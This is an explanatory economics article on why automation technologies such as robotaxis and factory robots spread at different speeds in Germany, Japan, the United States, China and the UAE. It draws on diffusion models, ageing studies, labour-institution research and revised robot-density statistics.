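# Why the same automation technology spreads at different speeds in different countries

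## How the spread of a technology is measured and explained

Technology diffusion is the spread of an available technology among those who could use it. Its speed differs between countries, often widely, even where the same companies offer much the same machine. Robotaxis, cars that drive themselves within a defined area and carry paying passengers, are a current example. Since August 2026, riders in two districts of Dubai have been able to order one through the Uber app with nobody at the wheel (Cabral 2026, *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*). The driving system comes from Baidu, a Chinese internet company. In Munich, Uber began offering robotaxi rides in November 2026, with a system from another Chinese company, Momenta. Only selected customers can take part, and a safety operator rides along (Dernbach 2026, *Robotaxis*).

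Germany, Japan, China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differ in how fast they have taken up factory robots and care robots, which help nursing-home staff lift, move and monitor residents. Economists have studied such gaps since the 1950s, and they start by separating when a technology arrives in a country from how much people then use it.

### Adoption lag and intensity of use

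The adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its first use in a given country. Intensity of use is how much a country uses the technology once it has arrived, relative to the size of its economy or workforce. A country can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Dubai has a short lag for driverless taxis but, so far, a low intensity. According to Emarat Al Youm's *مركبات الأجرة ذاتية القيادة «روبوتاكسي» تقطع 4 ملايين كيلومتر* (2026), the city's robotaxis had covered more than four million kilometres by August 2026 but had made only 7,613 customer trips. That is about one trip for every 525 kilometres, so the cars drove most of the distance without a customer. Baidu's local partner planned 50 driverless cars for the first year, compared with a fleet of over 6,000 taxis and limousines, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Taxi Company and Baidu's Apollo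 Go Launch Fully Driverless Commercial Ride-Hailing*.

The usual measure of how intensively factories use robots is robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which collects sales data from nearly all robot suppliers and uses them to estimate the operational stock, meaning the robots in service at the end of a year. Density also depends on the count of workers. A country with 500,000 robots and 10 million manufacturing workers has a density of 500, but if statisticians revise the number of workers to 12.5 million, the density falls to 400 with the same number of robots. The IFR has revised its figure for China. Density also doesn't measure how many firms own robots. For the same number of workers, it is identical whether ten factories have ten robots each or a hundred factories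 have one each.

### The S-shaped curve

The share of firms or farms that have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. The classic demonstration is Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, a study of why American farmers switched to hybrid seed corn at such different dates and speeds. Zvi Griliches, an economist, fitted a logistic curve to the data for each state and for smaller crop-reporting districts:

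Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Y(t) is the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The slope b sets how fast adoption rises, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption rises fastest at t = −a/b, when it reaches half the ceiling. It takes about 4.4/b years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, so halving b doubles that time.

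Griliches used this curve to summarise local differences as an origin, a slope and a ceiling for each area, and could then look for the causes of each. He traced the differences in origin to two delays: breeders needed time to develop hybrids that suited a particular area, and seed producers took time to enter it. Farmers in late areas may have been as willing as any others to use the seed but had nobody to buy it from. Griliches attributed geographic differences in how much farmers used the seed to the profitability of using it, as the subtitle of *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* (Griliches, 1960) states. That paper, published in *Science*, also showed the same S-shaped curve for labour-saving farm machines, including combines, corn pickers and balers.

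The logistic curve describes the spread of a technology but does not explain it. The curve is a function of time, which Griliches, looking back on this work, called "essentially exogenous", meaning that it comes from outside the analysis. To explain the spread, researchers have to relate the curve's three numbers to something else.

### What two centuries of data show

The share of households with a telephone cannot exceed 100 percent, and a household with four telephones counts the same as a household with one. The number of telephones has no such limit and keeps growing with income long after every household has one. This is why the S-curve does not fit when researchers count quantities instead of shares, as Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*.

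Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, therefore used a different curve, which Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* The method rests on a regularity. If one plots the logarithm of, say, telephone lines relative to national income, the line climbs steeply at first and then flattens, and its shape is roughly the same in every country. Two things differ:

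- A country that adopted late has its curve shifted to the right. The size of the shift is the adoption lag, and a lag longer by ten years means reaching any given level ten years later.
- A country that uses the technology sparingly has its curve shifted down. This drop is the shortfall in intensity, and it persists after the curve has flattened.

The economists infer the lag from how a country's curve bends, so they do not need to know the date of its first telephone. At a given moment, the country whose curve is flattening faster must have started more recently. They measure the lag from the year of invention rather than from first use, so their lags are somewhat longer than the definition above would give.

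Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 years for the internet. Non-Western countries used the technologies on average 47% as intensively as Western countries.

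Their main result is that technologies now arrive nearly everywhere at nearly the same time, but the gap in how much people use them has grown. Their fitted trend lines imply that a technology from 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. For a technology from 1983, the year they assign to the internet, the figures are about 11 and 14 years. Over the same span, the fitted intensity of use outside the West fell from about 55% of the Western level to about 24%.

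That result needs some care when applied to robots. Only 65% of the country-technology pairs gave estimates that were both plausible and precise. The "Western" group, taken from the economic historian Angus Maddison, includes Germany, Japan and the United States but neither China nor the UAE, so the averages do not explain why Germany and Japan differ from each other. Comin and Mestieri also state that they do not try to explain why use diverged. Their model allows for barriers, such as interest groups that use politics to limit a technology, and for missing complements, such as roads for cars, but it combines them in one number.

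*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a newer working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies. Lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000, and intensity converges again for technologies from after 1990. However, the convergence rests on three generations of mobile telephone network, and the data for these networks count the people covered, whether or not they use the network. The convergence is therefore weak evidence about machines that a firm has to buy and install.

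The same researchers split up the variation in lags. Taken alone, technology accounts for about 58% of the variation and country for about 28%, while the two together account for 72%. An earlier draft of their paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), attributed 54% to technology, 18% to country and 11% to the overlap between them, and left 17% unexplained. The type of technology therefore matters more than the country, so a comparison of German robots with Emirati taxis would mostly reflect differences between the two technologies.

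### Payback time

None of these estimates shows what goes on in the mind of a factory manager. A simple formula gets closer. Payback time is the number of years a machine needs to earn back its price through the costs it saves:

payback time = (price − subsidy) / (wages saved − upkeep − expected liability cost)

All amounts below the line are per year. Expected liability cost is the chance of an accident in a year multiplied by what the owner would have to pay for it. In practice, it is the insurance premium. As an invented example, suppose a robot costs 200,000 dollars, replaces two workers and needs 10,000 dollars a year in upkeep.

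| Situation | Net price | Saving per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of 60,000 per worker | 200,000 | 110,000 | 1.8 years |
| Same, with 5,000 a year of expected liability | 200,000 | 105,000 | 1.9 years |
| Wage of 15,000 per worker | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10 years |
| Same, with a 50% subsidy | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 years |
| Same, with the subsidy and 5,000 of expected liability | 100,000 | 15,000 | 6.7 years |

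The liability cost is the same in both places, but it adds about a month where wages are high and well over a year and a half where they are low, because the margin there is smaller. The same legal rule can therefore matter a great deal in one country and hardly at all in another.

The formula can also produce an S-curve. Suppose every firm buys once payback falls to three years. The robot is then worth buying at wages above roughly 38,000 dollars without a subsidy, or above about 22,000 dollars if the state pays half the price. Firms pay different wages, most of them near the middle of the range. As robots get cheaper, a few high-wage firms buy first, then the large middle group, then the remaining low-wage firms, so the total number of adopters follows an S-curve. Fink and colleagues call explanations of this type rank models and contrast them with epidemic models, in which firms learn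 from earlier adopters and adoption spreads like an infection. Both produce an S-curve, so it is impossible to tell from the shape alone which is at work.

The payback formula leaves out interest, the cost of reorganising a plant and any change in the quality of the product. It also applies only if the buyer is allowed to install the machine. Often a regulator, union or insurer can stop or delay a deployment, and the payback time is then irrelevant until they give way.

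### Seven explanations and what each predicts

Public discussion of why automation spreads faster in some countries than in others tends to focus on regulation, labour markets, liability law and culture. A country's mix of industries, who pays for the machine, and where the machine's supplier is located deserve equal attention as explanations.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
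|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Use begins soon after a permit or a new law; machines that need no permit spread on their own schedule | Years of legal permission and few machines |
| Labour markets | Use rises with the wage, or the scarcity, of the workers a machine replaces; unions delay it or win conditions | Heavy use where such workers are cheap and plentiful |
| Liability law | Machines that can injure strangers spread more slowly where owners or makers pay more for harm, or where nobody knows who pays | Similar speeds under very different rules |
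| Culture | People who like robots use more of every kind, at equal wages, prices and rules | Warm attitudes and little use |
| Industry mix | The gap shrinks when one compares car plants with car plants | A gap just as large within each industry |
| Who pays | Use follows subsidies and insurers' payments and stalls when they end | Fast spread among buyers who pay in full |
| Location of the supplier | Machines come first to the maker's home market or to a place where it sets up a base | Earlier use in places far from any supplier |

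Regulation and the supplier's location should show up mainly in the lag, wages and industry mix mainly in the intensity. Subsidies can shift either.

In practice, several explanations are offered together. In Xia (2026), *Letter from Mideast*, an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the Baidu manager Chen Qiang credits the UAE's modern infrastructure, efficient regulation and strong demand. Suppliers have reason to praise the places where they operate, and Momenta (2025) likewise praised Munich's openness to innovation when it announced its tests there. A supplier's location is also linked to the local rules. According to Dubai Media Office, in January 2026 Baidu received Dubai's first permit for testing without a safety driver and opened an operations hub in the city, its first outside China. It is unclear from these dates whether the permit attracted the company or the company's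 interest led to the permit.

### What comparison can separate

Comparing one machine across several countries removes the largest source of variation, the technology itself. But the countries still differ in many ways at the same time, including their wages, courts, attitudes and industries.

Comparing several machines within one country holds the courts, the general wage level and the national temperament constant, while the need for a permit, the danger to bystanders and the identity of the payer vary from machine to machine. Suppose country A adopts factory robots two years before country B but driverless taxis five years after it. A trait that speeds up all machines in A, such as a general fondness for robots, cannot explain both results. The cause must affect the two machines differently, as a permit that only the taxi needs would. In the terms of Fink and colleagues, we subtract the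 effects of the country and of the technology and study the remainder.

This test can miss cultural attitudes that are specific to one kind of machine. People might welcome a robot on an assembly line but dislike one in a bedroom, and only surveys that ask about each machine separately can detect that difference.

Such reversals are also fairly rare. Comin and colleagues found that countries rank very similarly in adoption from one technology to the next, which points to broad national causes. They also found that, for a typical technology, adoption differs between countries about five times as much as income per head does, so wealth is unlikely to be the only such cause.

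A comparison of five countries cannot prove any of these explanations. With seven candidate causes and only five cases, many different weightings of the causes will fit the record for one machine perfectly. Adding more machines helps less than it seems to, because the countries keep the same ranks and the same suppliers choose which countries to enter. Griliches could compare many districts that grew one crop under one federal government, whereas the five countries differ in size and form of government and were not chosen at random. The comparison can still refute a claim that some condition is necessary, if one country uses a machine heavily without meeting that condition.

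Timing also makes the youngest technologies harder to compare. If two countries follow identical S-curves with a slope of 1 per year, but one is three years behind, the leader's use is about twenty times the follower's while both are near the bottom (e³ ≈ 20). A decade later they may be level. A gap in the use of driverless taxis in 2026 could therefore reflect a short delay or a lasting difference in how much two countries will ever use them, and the early figures would look the same either way.

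## Factory robots in Germany, Japan and the United States

German factories had 449 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, Japanese factories 446 and American factories 307, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Germany ranked third in the world, Japan fourth and the United States eighth, with South Korea (1,220) and Singapore (818) far ahead. Adjusting for wages changes the rankings, most of all for China. All three countries were well above the world average of 132, but the United States, the richest of them, had only about two thirds as many robots per manufacturing worker as the other two.

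New purchases now show the opposite pattern. The latest figures, from September 2026, are in the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 449 | under 25,000 | −8% |
| Japan | 446 | 36,219 | −19% |
| United States | 307 | almost 38,500 | +12% |

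The United States overtook Japan in 2025 to become the second-largest market after China. Countries can rank differently on installations and density because density depends on the operational stock, which firms build up over many years. The federation puts the average life of a robot at about 12 years, so density in 2024 reflects what factories have bought since about 2012, and a single good or bad year changes it only slightly. Installation figures also don't adjust for the number of workers, and the United States spreads its new robots over many more workers than Germany does.

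Japan may have reached the point where new robots only replace old ones. It has roughly 440,000 robots, based on China's stock of two million being about 4.5 times as large. If Japan's robots were evenly spread in age, it would retire about 37,000 a year, about as many as it installed in 2025. This is a rough estimate, because actual retirements depend on how many robots Japanese firms bought around 2013. The International Federation of Robotics expects Japanese demand to grow slightly and thinks a major recovery is unlikely in the short to medium term.

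The gap took decades to build up, so its cause must also work over decades. The most thoroughly studied candidate is the age of the workforce.

### Why a shortage of middle-aged workers raises robot use

Japan and Germany are ageing faster than the United States. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that this explains much of the difference in robot use. Their model divides a firm's work into production tasks, such as welding and assembly, and support tasks, such as bookkeeping and sales. Production tasks need strength and dexterity, so in the model workers aged 21 to 55, whom the economists call "middle-aged", do them, and older workers do the support tasks.

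A machine can do some of the production tasks. The firm uses it for such a task if

W / A > P

W is the wage of production workers, A is a worker's output relative to the machine's, and P is the cost of renting the machine. As with the payback formula, the machine is worth having only above a certain wage, but here that wage also depends on the worker's productivity. If a machine costs 50,000 dollars a year and produces as much as one worker, the firm switches once the wage passes 50,000 dollars. If the worker produces 20% more than the machine, the wage has to pass 60,000 dollars.

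Ageing raises W, the wage of production workers. As large generations pass 55 and smaller ones follow, production workers become scarce relative to support workers. More tasks then become worth automating, and more firms automate. The higher wage also gives machine makers a reason to develop robots for tasks that robots could not do before. The model therefore predicts that ageing countries will both use and invent more automation.

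The argument depends on people moving out of production work as they age. In American census data, the ratio of blue-collar to white-collar and service jobs falls sharply from about age 50 to 55. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that where robots arrived in the United States, the losses in jobs and wages fell mainly on people aged 35 to 54. The losses were mild for those just above 55, and there were none above 65. Robots therefore seem to compete with the age group that becomes scarce.

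### The evidence from sixty countries

The main test compares 60 countries between 1993 and 2014:

yearly increase in robots per 1,000 industrial workers = β × ageing + controls + error

Ageing here means the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. It is 0.51 for Germany and 0.28 for the United States. The measure extends past the robot data to 2025 because a firm buying a machine that lasts 12 years has to think about the workers it will be able to hire later. The controls are world region, income per head, population, schooling and the age structure in 1990. The number of workers is held at its 1990 level so jobs lost to robots cannot inflate the result.

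The estimate of β is 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22. An additional 20 points of ageing, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, is associated with about 0.15 more robots per 1,000 workers each year. Over the 21 years this adds up to three robots per 1,000 workers, half the gap that opened between the two countries.

This correlation could have other causes. Young people move to countries with plenty of work, so a country's age structure may partly be a result of what happens in its factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used past birth rates as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects robot use only through ageing. They predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which were not influenced by robot use decades later, and compared only the predicted ageing with robot use. The estimate barely changed, rising to 0.78.

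Birth rates could still reflect a lasting trait of a country, such as an early start in industry, that also favours robots. The economists therefore split the data into two periods, 1993–2005 and 2005–2014, and checked whether the same country bought more robots in the period when it aged faster. It did, and the effect was similar in size, but the margin of error was much wider. In one version of the test, for the rich countries of the OECD, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

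Two further checks support the link between ageing and robot adoption. Current and expected ageing predict robot purchases after 1993, but ageing before 1990 does not. Ageing is also associated with higher imports of other automated factory equipment, such as numerically controlled machines and automatic welding machines, but not of manual machine tools, vending machines or computers. The link therefore does not reflect a general liking for machines in older societies.

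Acemoglu and Restrepo had to leave Japan out of the regression because the federation counted some dedicated machinery there as robots until 2000, so the Japanese series is not comparable over time. They also left out the United Arab Emirates, which has few robots and a population shaped by immigration. Japan is included in a similar comparison of robot exports, where ageing explains even more than it does for robot use.

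### Half or a third?

The introduction of the paper credits ageing with "close to a half" of the variation between countries in the adoption of robots and other automation technologies. Further on, and again in the conclusion, the figure for robots is about 35%. The university's summary for the public, MIT News' *Study*, also gives 35%. The paper contains several percentages that are easy to confuse:

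| Share | What ageing explains |
|---|---|
| 35% | Differences between 60 countries in how fast robots per worker increased, with ageing as the only factor |
| 48% | The same differences, with ageing and world region taken together |
| just over 20% | Differences between countries in robot imports |
| about 50% | Differences between countries in robot exports |
| 50% | The gap between Germany and the United States in added robots, if every country counts equally |
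| about 80% | The same gap, if countries with more manufacturing count for more |

Acemoglu and Restrepo do not say which figure "close to a half" refers to. It fits both the 48% and the export figure, but the 48% includes the effect of region and the export figure is about selling robots. The right number for the use of robots is 35%, though this estimate has changed between versions of the research. Acemoglu and Restrepo's (2019) slides for an earlier draft, *Demographics and Automation*, gave 40% for 52 countries.

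MIT News reports that ageing explains 80% of the gap between Germany and the United States, a figure that comes from the weighted version. The range for these two countries is therefore 50% to 80%, well above the share that ageing explains worldwide.

### The same test inside the United States

Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared places within one country, to hold national laws and attitudes constant. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, each a group of counties that roughly forms one local labour market. No data exist on the number of robots in each zone, so they recorded whether it had any robot integrators, the firms that install, program and maintain robots. Integrators tend to settle near their customers. About 20% of zones had at least one.

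Zones that aged 10 points more were 6.45 percentage points more likely to have an integrator. Without the birth-rate instrument, the effect is only about a quarter as large and statistically weak, probably because Americans move between regions far more readily than people move between countries. Young workers go where industry is doing well, which hides the effect of ageing. The measure is also crude, since a zone with one small integrator counts the same as Detroit. Still, the result agrees in direction with the comparison of countries.

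### Where the robot makers are

Ageing may also explain why so many robot makers are in Germany and Japan. The two countries have six major producers each, and the United States has one. Factories in Germany and Japan built over 80% of the robots installed worldwide in 2017. If being near a supplier made robots cheaper or easier to get, that could explain the low robot density in the United States.

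Robot prices vary only slightly between six large economies for which data exist, so there is little sign that being near robot makers makes robots cheaper. The comparison of exports suggests that demand for robots partly led to local production. Firms in ageing countries wanted robots, and local engineering companies learned to build them and later sold them abroad. On this account, American factories have been buying machines designed for other countries' labour shortages. Despite its distance from the makers, the United States installed more robots than Japan in 2025.

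### How much the car industry explains

Almost half of all robots in OECD countries are used to make motor vehicles, according to Presidente's *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (2022). A country with a large car industry will therefore have a high robot density even if its plants are no more automated than similar plants elsewhere.

The gap between the United States and Germany is smaller among car plants than across industry as a whole. In 2013, car makers in Japan, South Korea, France and Belgium used roughly 100 robots per 1,000 employees, and those in the United States used 20 fewer than those in Germany. If German car plants were near the Japanese level, American ones had about a fifth fewer robots per worker. Across all industry in 2014, the United States had 8.4 robots per 1,000 industrial workers, about half the German figure of 17.1, while Japan had 13.8. This does not prove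 that the size of the car industry explains the rest of the gap, because American factories in other industries could also be further behind German ones.

The car industry is clearly too small to be the main cause of Germany's lead over the United States, which was 142 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024. If car plants everywhere have 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers and all other factories have 300, each additional percentage point of manufacturing workers in car plants adds 7 to a country's density. The car industry could then produce the whole gap only if its share of the workforce were 20 points higher in Germany. If car plants have 1,500 robots per 10,000 workers, each point adds 12, and the difference would have to be about 12 points. Even then, at least one German factory worker in eight would have to build cars, and no American could. A difference of four points would account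 for 28 to 48 of the 142, or between a fifth and a third of the gap. These densities are assumptions, so the result is only an order of magnitude.

It explains even less of the similarity between Germany and Japan, which have reached almost the same robot density partly in different ways. Japan also had almost 80 robots per 1,000 employees in electronics in 2013, as did South Korea, while other OECD countries had 15 or fewer.

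Industry mix does not explain the effect of ageing. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 19 industries across 58 countries and found that, within the same industry, fast-ageing countries installed more robots than slow-ageing ones. The effect was strongest in industries where the work suits robots or the workforce is relatively young. A 10-point increase in ageing was associated with 0.25 more robots a year per 1,000 workers in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, but only 0.05 more in textiles.

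Where car makers buy a large share of a country's robots, installations also rise and fall with their investment plans. Car makers remain the largest buyers of robots in Germany, but the International Federation of Robotics reports that their share is shrinking.

### Do strong unions and strict labour law bring more robots or fewer?

Economists have two opposite expectations about labour institutions, and both follow from the same problem, which they call holdup. A firm buys equipment before it bargains over wages. Once the equipment is in place, workers can threaten to stop production, and the firm will lose whatever part of its investment it cannot recover elsewhere. This unrecoverable part is the sunk cost. Presidente writes the resulting wage as

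w = β × [revenue − capital cost × (1 − σ)]

Here β is the bargaining power of workers, between 0 and 1, and σ is the share of the capital that is lost if production stops. With revenue of 100, a capital cost of 60 and β = 0.5, the wage is 20 if the firm can resell all its equipment (σ = 0) and 50 if it can resell none (σ = 1). In the second case, the firm has 50 left to pay for equipment that cost 60, so it would have done better not to invest.

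Strong labour therefore discourages investment in most equipment. Robots that replace workers are an exception, because a firm that fears holdup may buy more of them to avoid bargaining with workers. Strong labour should therefore raise robot use most in industries with high sunk costs. Car making is the best example, because a press that stamps one maker's body panels is of little use to anyone else.

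Presidente found that countries with higher union membership in 1994 added more robots per worker over the next two decades, as did countries whose constitutions protect labour rights. He then compared 18 industries across OECD countries from 1993 to 2015. He measured sunk costs by the share of second-hand equipment in each American industry's capital spending, reasoning that firms buy little used equipment where it is hard to resell. He excluded the United States from the comparison so that American labour relations could not distort it. In industries with above-average sunk costs, stronger labour institutions were associated with roughly 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per 1,000 workers a year. This held for constitutional rights, employee representation and the share of workers covered by union agreements, but not for union membership. Only the result for employee representation is statistically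 significant at the 5% level.

Dismissal law seems to have the opposite effect. In *Robots and Labor Regulation*, Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) studied 18 European countries and the United States from 2006 to 2016. They scored workers' protection against dismissal from 0 to 1 on nine points of law and related the average to the growth of robots per worker in each industry. Robots spread more slowly where protection was stronger. They argue that a firm cannot save wages with a robot if it has to keep the workers, and that any investment is riskier when a firm cannot shrink in a downturn. In support of this, they found that only rules restricting the grounds for dismissal mattered, not rules about procedure.

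*Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) compared individual workplaces, using a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 establishments across the European Union. About a quarter had a union, a works council or another official body that represents staff, and about 7% used robots. Workplaces with such a body were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots than otherwise similar workplaces without one, a difference of about a fifth of the average rate.

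| Study | Labour institution | Measure of robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidente | Labour rights, representation, unions | New robots per 1,000 employees, by industry | More where sunk costs are high |
| Traverso and colleagues | Protection against dismissal | Ten-year growth in robots per worker, by industry | Fewer, but the effect fades in capital-intensive industries |
| Belloc and colleagues | Staff body in the workplace | Whether the workplace uses any robots | More |

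Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Presidente's main regression removes all differences between countries and tests only whether labour's strength matters more in some industries than in others, so it cannot show whether strong labour raises robot use in a country as a whole. Traverso and colleagues estimated both things. They found a negative effect overall and, as the holdup argument predicts, a positive one that grows with the capital intensity of the industry. In the most capital-intensive industries the two effects cancel out. The two studies agree on how the effect differs between industries, which is the only question they both tested.

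Protection against dismissal makes it costly to replace workers after a robot has arrived, whereas a staff body can make it easier to bring the robot in, because workers are more willing to share what they know and to retrain when they are represented. Belloc and colleagues found evidence for this account. The link between staff bodies and robots was stronger in countries with weak dismissal protection and in workplaces with unpleasant and physically demanding jobs. Staff bodies' influence over training, working time and the organisation of work largely accounted for the link. Past strikes did not predict robot use, although one would expect them to if employers were buying robots to weaken labour.

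None of these studies establishes causation. The dismissal scores hardly change over the years, so Traverso and colleagues in effect compared 19 legal systems that differ in many other ways. Acemoglu and Restrepo, who covered 60 countries over a longer period, found that strict employment protection and union bargaining are both associated with more robots, which contradicts the finding on dismissal. The closest evidence to an experiment comes from Italy, where workers in firms with more than 15 employees have the right to set up a staff body. Belloc and colleagues compared firms just above and just below that size and found that representation had no statistically significant effect on robot purchases, although it raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points.

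In these three countries, labour institutions explain less than ageing does. Union agreements cover well below 20% of workers in both Japan and the United States, yet Japan has almost the same robot density as Germany, so heavy robot use does not require strong unions. Dismissal law does not explain the pattern either. If limits on dismissal slowed the adoption of robots, the United States should be ahead, since its law places no substantive limits on dismissal, but it is behind.

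### German works councils

German workers have an unusual amount of say over how their plants are run. In any plant with at least five permanent employees, they can elect a works council, and in 2015 about 41% of German workers had one. The share was 9% in plants with 5 to 50 employees and 89% in plants with more than 500. Management has to consult the council about new technology, but the council cannot forbid robots, whereas some dockworkers' contracts restrict the machines themselves. The council can veto dismissals, and only a labour court can overrule it.

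Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, examined what happened when German plants bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They combined a survey of plants with the employment records of 17,721 production workers in 718 plants. They matched each worker in a plant that adopted robots to a similar worker in a plant that did not, where both plants were in the same industry and had the same works council status. Then they compared how the two groups fared in plants with and without a council.

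Plants with a works council were as likely as others to use robots or to start using them, and they had about the same number of robots per worker. However, the share of their robots that work behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. These robots are usually larger and more productive. Plants with councils also trained a larger share of their workers. The difference was about 5 percentage points before the robots arrived, 14.5 points while they were being introduced, and 7 points afterwards.

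Councils had a clearer effect on workers. Three years after a plant installed its first robots, workers in plants with a council were about 4 percentage points more likely to still work there than their matched counterparts. In plants without a council, robots did not improve retention, and workers' chances of having a job anywhere fell by about 1 percentage point. Workers aged 55 and over gained the most from a council, which raised their employment rate by about 2 percentage points. Wages in routine manual jobs were about 3.5% higher than they would have been without a council, because the council prevented pay cuts.

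Plants with councils may choose different machines because a council forces the firm to bear some of the cost of displacing people. Barely profitable projects would then no longer be worth doing, and the firm would pick robots that raise output more. After adoption, value added per worker, a measure of productivity, was about 30% higher in plants with councils, compared with a smaller and statistically uncertain lead before it. This part of the study rests on fewer than 210 plants, and Findeisen and colleagues treat it as a description, not as proof of an effect. Plants with councils already tend to be larger and better run. Belloc and colleagues also cite contrary evidence on other technologies from an earlier German study, in which plants with councils used fewer digital technologies, except where many workers had physically demanding jobs.

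The protection councils gave workers also depended on how easily a firm could find new staff. Where job seekers were plentiful, councils kept more workers in automating plants. Where labour was scarce, workers stayed at similar rates with or without a council, because employers already had reason to keep them.

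## Factory robots in China

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The United States, the next-largest market, installed about a ninth as many. Chinese makers of electrical and electronic goods took 96,400 of the new robots, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

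Most of the growth in China's factory robots is recent. *The Rise of Robots in China* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2019) puts sales at 380 robots in 2000 and 23,000 in 2012. China has had the world's largest operational stock since 2016. That stock passed one million in 2021 and reached 2,027,000 in 2024, according to the IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

China has an enormous number of factory workers, and in April 2026 the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) sharply lowered its figure for the country's robot density.

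### From third place to 22nd

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) report *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) found that China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023. This was the third-highest density in the world, ahead of Germany (429), Japan (419) and the United States (295). In the IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, Takayuki Ito, the federation's president at the time, put China's manufacturing workforce at around 37 million people.

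That number is much too low, as Michael pointed out in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*. It nearly matches the Chinese statistical yearbook's count of manufacturing workers in "urban non-private units", which was 35.8 million in 2023. This category leaves out private companies and rural firms, and it dates from the planned economy, when few private companies existed. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024) gives 104.8 million manufacturing workers in companies and other legal entities at the end of 2023, and another 18.4 million in self-employed units, such as small family workshops.

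The new figure from the IFR is 166 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024, which ranks China 22nd in the world and sixth in Asia. The federation attributed the change to updated labour data from China's statistics bureau. The size of the new workforce follows from the stock:

2,027,000 / 166 × 10,000 ≈ 122 million workers

This is close to the census total with the self-employed included. Michael had estimated a density of 167 for 2023, and the IFR's figure looks like a confirmation. The two numbers agree partly by coincidence, because she divided a smaller stock by a smaller workforce:

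| Robots in operation | With 105 million workers | With 122 million workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: about 1.76 million | 167 (Michael) | 144 |
| 2024: 2.03 million | 193 | 166 (IFR) |

The IFR also says that density rose by 17% in 2024, which implies about 142 for 2023, well below Michael's estimate. The figure of 193 is probably fairer for comparisons with the United States, because the American workforce of 12.9 million implied by the IFR's data matches a payroll survey that leaves out the self-employed. On either count, China's density is well below that of the United States (307) and less than half that of Germany (449).

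The correction also lowered the world average robot density, from 162 in 2023 to 132 in 2024, even though the number of robots had grown. Old and new figures therefore can't be compared to show how density changed over time.

The old workforce figure also exaggerated how fast China was catching up. In the IFR data reproduced in Ma's *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?* (2024), China's robot stock grew 2.4-fold between 2017 and 2021, while its robot density grew 3.3-fold. This implies that the workforce used to calculate density shrank from 52 million to 37 million. But employment in industrial companies fell by only 0.8% between 2018 and 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024). Many workers had presumably moved to private companies, where the old count missed them.

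China's robot density is low partly because it started late. Its factories bought very few robots before 2013. In 2025, they installed 29 to 34 per 10,000 manufacturing workers, depending on how the workforce is counted, compared with about 30 in the United States. If both countries kept buying at these rates and robots lasted 12 years, both would end up with roughly 350 to 400 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers.

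### The claim that China uses 12 times as many robots

Factory workers earn less in China than in the United States, so replacing them with robots saves less money, and one would expect Chinese factories to have far fewer robots. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, has tried to estimate how many robots a country should have given its wages, using a method from *Which Nations Really Lead in Industrial Robot Adoption?*, its 2018 report on 27 countries.

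ITIF started with a robot system that costs 250,000 dollars, runs two shifts a day and replaces two workers per shift, with 10% of the labour kept on to operate it. It calculated the payback time at each country's average pay for factory workers. It then assumed that robot use should rise in the same proportion as payback gets faster. Its results fit this formula:

actual use / expected use = (density / world average density) × (payback time / average payback time)

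In 2017, China had about 2.5 times as many factory robots per worker as expected from its wages, South Korea had 3.4 times as many, and the United States had about half as many. The calculation assumes that the number of robots per worker is inversely proportional to payback time, which is how long a robot takes to save its price in wages. South Korea's payback time was 15 months, 0.41 times the average, so its expected number of robots per worker was about 2.4 times the world average. It had 710 robots per 10,000 workers, 8.35 times the world average of 85.

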